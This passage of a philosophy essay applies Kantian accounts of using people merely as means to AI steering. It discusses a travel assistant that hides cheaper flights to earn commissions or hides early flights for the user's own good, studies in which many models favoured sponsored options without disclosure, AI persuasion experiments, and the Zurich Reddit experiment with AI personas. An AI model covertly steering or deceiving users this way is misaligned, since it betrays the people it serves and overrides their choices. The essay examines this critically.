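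Steering people for their own good is harder to classify. Schubert (2015) distinguishes paternalistic nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out, from nudges that serve other purposes, such as protecting the environment. A landlord who signs his tenants up for green electricity by default uses them, even if the cause is good, because he relies on their inertia to serve an end other than their own good. In the pension case, the end is the employee's retirement income. Kerstein's definition still counts this as use, since the plan relies on her not opting out. Kleingeld could deny that it is use, as she does for the jogger, and Parfit finds it implausible that doctors use the patients they treat. If they are right, the prohibition on using people merely as means doesn't apply to purely benevolent steering, and anyone who objects to it has to appeal to the other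 half of Kant's formula.

However, Schubert notes that nudges typically work by using people's cognitive biases. If a surgeon who repairs a patient's heart with a vein from his leg is using him, then someone who uses an employee's inertia for her benefit seems to be using her too.

### Three of twelve flights

Suppose a woman asks the AI assistant on a travel site for a flight to Lisbon next Friday. Twelve flights have seats, and the assistant shows her three without mentioning the other nine.

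If she asked for a direct flight under £150 and only three qualify, none of the consent readings forbids the assistant from showing her only those three. She requested this selection and can ask to see more, and the assistant shares her aim. It would be odd to say that anyone is using her. If six flights qualified, though, the assistant would need another reason for leaving out three of them, and that reason might be objectionable.

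Now suppose the three flights are from airlines that pay the site a commission, and each costs £60 more than a similar flight the assistant left out. The site uses her, because it plans to earn money from her purchase. On an actual consent reading, it uses her merely as a means, since she agreed to help finding a flight, not to pay extra so that the site could collect a commission. She can turn down all three flights, but like Kant's lender she can't refuse a plan she doesn't know about, so the site fails the possible consent test too.

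Hiding the cheaper flights is also wrong under Parfit's principle, because she would have no good reason to allow it if she could decide what the site did. It is wrong under the hybrid account too, because she cannot share the site's proximate end of selling her a more expensive ticket unless she would give up trying to save money, and the site has no reason to think she would.

The readings give different results if the sponsored flights are as cheap and convenient as the others. She then loses nothing, so she has sufficient reasons to agree and can share the end of buying one. The actual and possible consent readings still forbid what the agent does if knowing about the commission might have led her to look elsewhere.

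On Fahmy's account, the answer depends on whether the site owes her the information. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational assistants currently have no fiduciary duty to their users. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the client's best interests. The paper proposes that a fiduciary assistant should disclose any conflict of interest, just as a physician should disclose a financial stake in the success of a drug trial he recommends. If the site has a fiduciary duty, hiding the commission violates it even when the tickets cost the same.

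*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models behave in this position by simulating a booking assistant whose owner earns commissions from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require them to. When they had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Many also failed to disclose the sponsorship.

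On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to users who seemed poor. That difference could matter on a rational consent reading, because a rich traveller who overpays loses less of what she has reason to care about. It doesn't matter on an actual consent reading, since neither traveller agreed to overpay.

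In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with twelve models, including ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, but only 1 per cent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Asking for a table is therefore an easy way to avoid the steering, but only travellers who suspect it have a reason to ask.

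### Steering the traveller for her own good

In a third version, the assistant has booked flights for the same woman before. She always takes the cheapest flight, which leaves at 5.40 in the morning, and then complains that she was too tired to enjoy her first day. This time the assistant leaves out every flight before eight o'clock without telling her. The later flights cost £60 more, but the site earns no more from them.

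Suppose a user asks an assistant for flights, and it leaves out the early ones to spare her an early morning, without telling her. If the assistant is using her, it fails the actual consent test, because she asked it to find flights, not to protect her from early mornings. It also fails the possible consent test, because she can't object to an omission she doesn't know about. It would pass that test if it told her it had left out the early flights and offered to show them.

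On Kerstein's shared-ends test, the traveller can share the assistant's proximate end of getting her onto a later flight if she would pay £60 to be rested. If she would rather have the money, she can't share it, and the hybrid account rules out the omission unless the assistant could reasonably believe that she can. The evidence for that belief is mixed, because she complained about being tired but kept booking the cheap flight. Fahmy could say that anyone who offers to find people flights owes them the truth about which flights there are, even if the reason for hiding some is kind.

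Parfit's principle allows the omission, since a good first day in Lisbon gives her sufficient reason to accept a later flight. Rational consent is the most permissive reading here because steering someone towards what is good for her nearly always gives her a reason to agree. As with White on the bridge, her reason to agree doesn't have to outweigh her reasons to refuse, so an assistant could steer her towards either the £60 or the sleep without violating the principle.

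Defenders of the other readings can grant that she will be better rested. They object that the assistant decided how much of her money a night's sleep is worth, when she was able to decide this herself and had given no sign of wanting help.

Parfit could reply that she must have sufficient reasons to accept the secrecy as well as the later flight. If the assistant could just as easily have told her about the cheap flight, she seems to have little reason to want it to keep quiet. But if she always takes the cheap flight when she sees it, secrecy gets her a night's sleep, and the principle allows it again.

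A duty of loyalty wouldn't clearly stop the assistant from hiding the cheap flights out of concern for her, either. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests that a fiduciary assistant could consider users' health and well-being more broadly, and so might not fulfil every request. It adds that where to draw this line matters a great deal, because an assistant that refuses too much denies its users autonomy.

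### Agreeing to be steered

The site's operator might answer all these objections by pointing to the terms of service, which say that the site personalises results and may receive commissions. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent to a general policy covers each application of it. The answer matters for AI assistants because one that asked permission each time it chose what to show first would be impractical.

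General consent clearly covers some steering. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) considers someone who makes an informed decision to join something she believes will openly manipulate her into changing her behaviour. Her consent would seem to make the manipulation ethical, although the paper notes that neither she nor the software's engineers may fully understand the consequences. Suppose a smoker installs an app that promises to shame him whenever he buys cigarettes. He has agreed to the shaming, even though he can't know in advance what the messages will be, but he hasn't agreed to let the app write to his daughter.

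A reasonable rule is that general consent covers the kinds of steering a person could expect from what she was told. If the traveller had told the assistant to use its judgment about what suits her, it could leave out the early flights, but not the flights that pay no commission. She should also be able to withdraw the instruction without losing the whole service. Otherwise she can avoid the steering only by leaving the site, which achieves little if every travel site does the same.

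A general warning may make little difference in practice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4 per cent chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. In that group 55.5 per cent chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop from 61.2 per cent.

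Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and they got a second chance to do so after learning what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored. About a third had kept their book the first time. The second time, this share fell by about five percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the group with the warning. So roughly one in seven of the people who had kept a book despite the warning took the dollar once they knew more. This is some evidence that the warning hadn't told them everything they wanted to know, which somewhat weakens the case that people who know about the steering don't mind it. But some may just have resented being part of an experiment, and most people didn't change their minds.

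On a rational consent reading, the answer can depend on whether we ask about a policy or a particular act. A woman who flies twice a year could sensibly prefer a free flight site, which sometimes shows her more expensive flights, to a site that charges a subscription, so she has sufficient reasons to agree to the free site's policy. But if she could decide what the site did this Friday, she would have it show her the cheaper flight. Parfit's principle applies to particular acts, so it seems to rule out each act of a policy that she has good reason to accept. His revised version, which concerns consent given in advance, could avoid this by in effect testing whether she could consent to the policy.

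### How well AI systems persuade

How much this matters depends on how much AI systems influence what people decide. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this influence in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

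The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved people 6.9 points, and the AI systems beat them by 5.9 points.

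Coaching the debaters against the AI didn't close the gap. But when the AI had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants talked to an AI system, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, or to an AI about something neutral. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 21.3 points.

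These were paid participants exchanging messages with strangers, and a pound is a small donation. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But even short-lived influence can help sell a flight, because it only needs to last until the traveller pays.

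Strong influence isn't necessarily objectionable. Someone who changes her mind because an AI system gave her good reasons has used her own judgment, and need not have been used merely as a means. But defenders of consent should worry that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants were largely unable to tell them apart. A person's agreement after such a conversation is weak evidence that she had the relevant information.

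The experiments are a good example of general consent. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but the participants had all given informed consent to take part in the research and could end a conversation after its second exchange.

### The Zurich experiment

The people in an earlier experiment had no such choice. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum had over 3.8 million members and that the team posted more than 1,700 comments.

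Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers also used a second AI system to infer people's age, race, gender, location and politics from their old posts, to make the replies more persuasive. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that a draft of the study claimed its comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. The draft measured this by "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds but which don't show how long the change lasts.

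The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) gives both sides. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

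The moderators replied that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but that this team hadn't asked and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. They contrasted the team with OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and the findings important, and said it had no power to block publication.

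It is easier to identify who used the forum's members than who used the open-source maintainer, because the researchers planned the study and reviewed the comments themselves. On an actual consent reading, they used the members merely as means. People who post on the forum agree to let others try to change their minds, but they hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, argue with software that the rules prohibited, or have a program guess their race. Permission from the moderators alone wouldn't have been enough, since moderators can't consent for millions of people. But the moderators could have announced the study and let members opt out.

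On the possible consent reading, the researchers come close to admitting a wrong when they defend the study. If telling people would have ruined it, the plan depended on their ignorance, which is what O'Neill objects to. As with the maintainer's unannounced drill, the researchers could have asked members to agree beforehand to some AI-written comments without knowing which ones. This might have made people more suspicious and the results less natural, but Hackenburg and colleagues later learned a great deal from people who had agreed to take part without knowing what they were talking to.

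Under Parfit's principle, the answer depends on the forum member. A man who wanted to hear the best case against his view of parking fines may have had sufficient reasons to accept arguments from an AI, especially if the research could help forums defend themselves against people with worse motives. A rape survivor who changed her mind because an AI posing as another survivor seemed to understand her would have much stronger reasons to refuse.

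The shared-ends test also permits part of the study. The researchers' proximate end was to change people's minds and measure how often they succeeded. Someone who has asked for counterarguments can often share that end, and then the hybrid account doesn't rule out using him. It does rule out using members who wanted to talk only to people and wouldn't have given up that aim. The forum's rules banned AI comments, so the researchers had good reason to expect many such members.

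We can apply Fahmy's account without knowing what each member wanted. If we owe it to people not to invent a rape to win an argument with them, the researchers used everyone who got such a comment merely as a means, including those it didn't persuade.

### Whether the wrong lies in the lack of consent

Jongepier and Wieland defend the Kantian approach in a chapter on microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individuals' interests or personalities. They argue that companies and political agents who manipulate people online act wrongly because they use people as mere means. In their view, the more common objections, which concern risks to people's autonomy, make the verdict depend on whether those risks are real and whether anything bad has happened. Their point seems right about the Zurich experiment. Even if the risks were minimal, as the university claimed, members can still fairly complain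 that nobody asked them.

But the argument still needs an account of when someone is used merely as a means. Suppose a political candidate's AI agent works out that a man cares about bus fares and sends him an honest message about her plan to cut them. If he never agreed to let anyone profile him, an actual consent reading may forbid this. Parfit's principle probably permits the message, since the man has reason to want to know about the plan.

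Other philosophers explain why manipulation is wrong without relying on use or consent. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* focuses on its threat to autonomy. Klenk thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence. A manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone because it works, not because it reveals reasons to her. Her behaviour is manipulated when this influence wrongs her and the wrong explains what she then does. For Klenk, it doesn't matter what sort of thing the manipulator is. If Iago, who tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, turned out to be a cyborg, Othello would have the same complaint. On this view, we can object to an AI agent's influence without deciding whether software can use anybody.

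The negligence account explains why steering the traveller for her own good, by hiding the early flights, can be manipulative even if it isn't a way of using her. The assistant could have reminded her how tired she was last time, which would have given her a reason to pay more. It left the flights out instead because that was more likely to work.

Klenk's treatment of consent is less convincing. He says that people who consent to manipulation in an experiment may still suffer an injustice, though perhaps one so minor that the manipulation is permissible or even welcome. But the smoker installed the shaming app because gentler reminders had failed. If the app does what he asked and he is glad of it, it is hard to see even a minor injustice to him, and the obvious explanation is that he consented.
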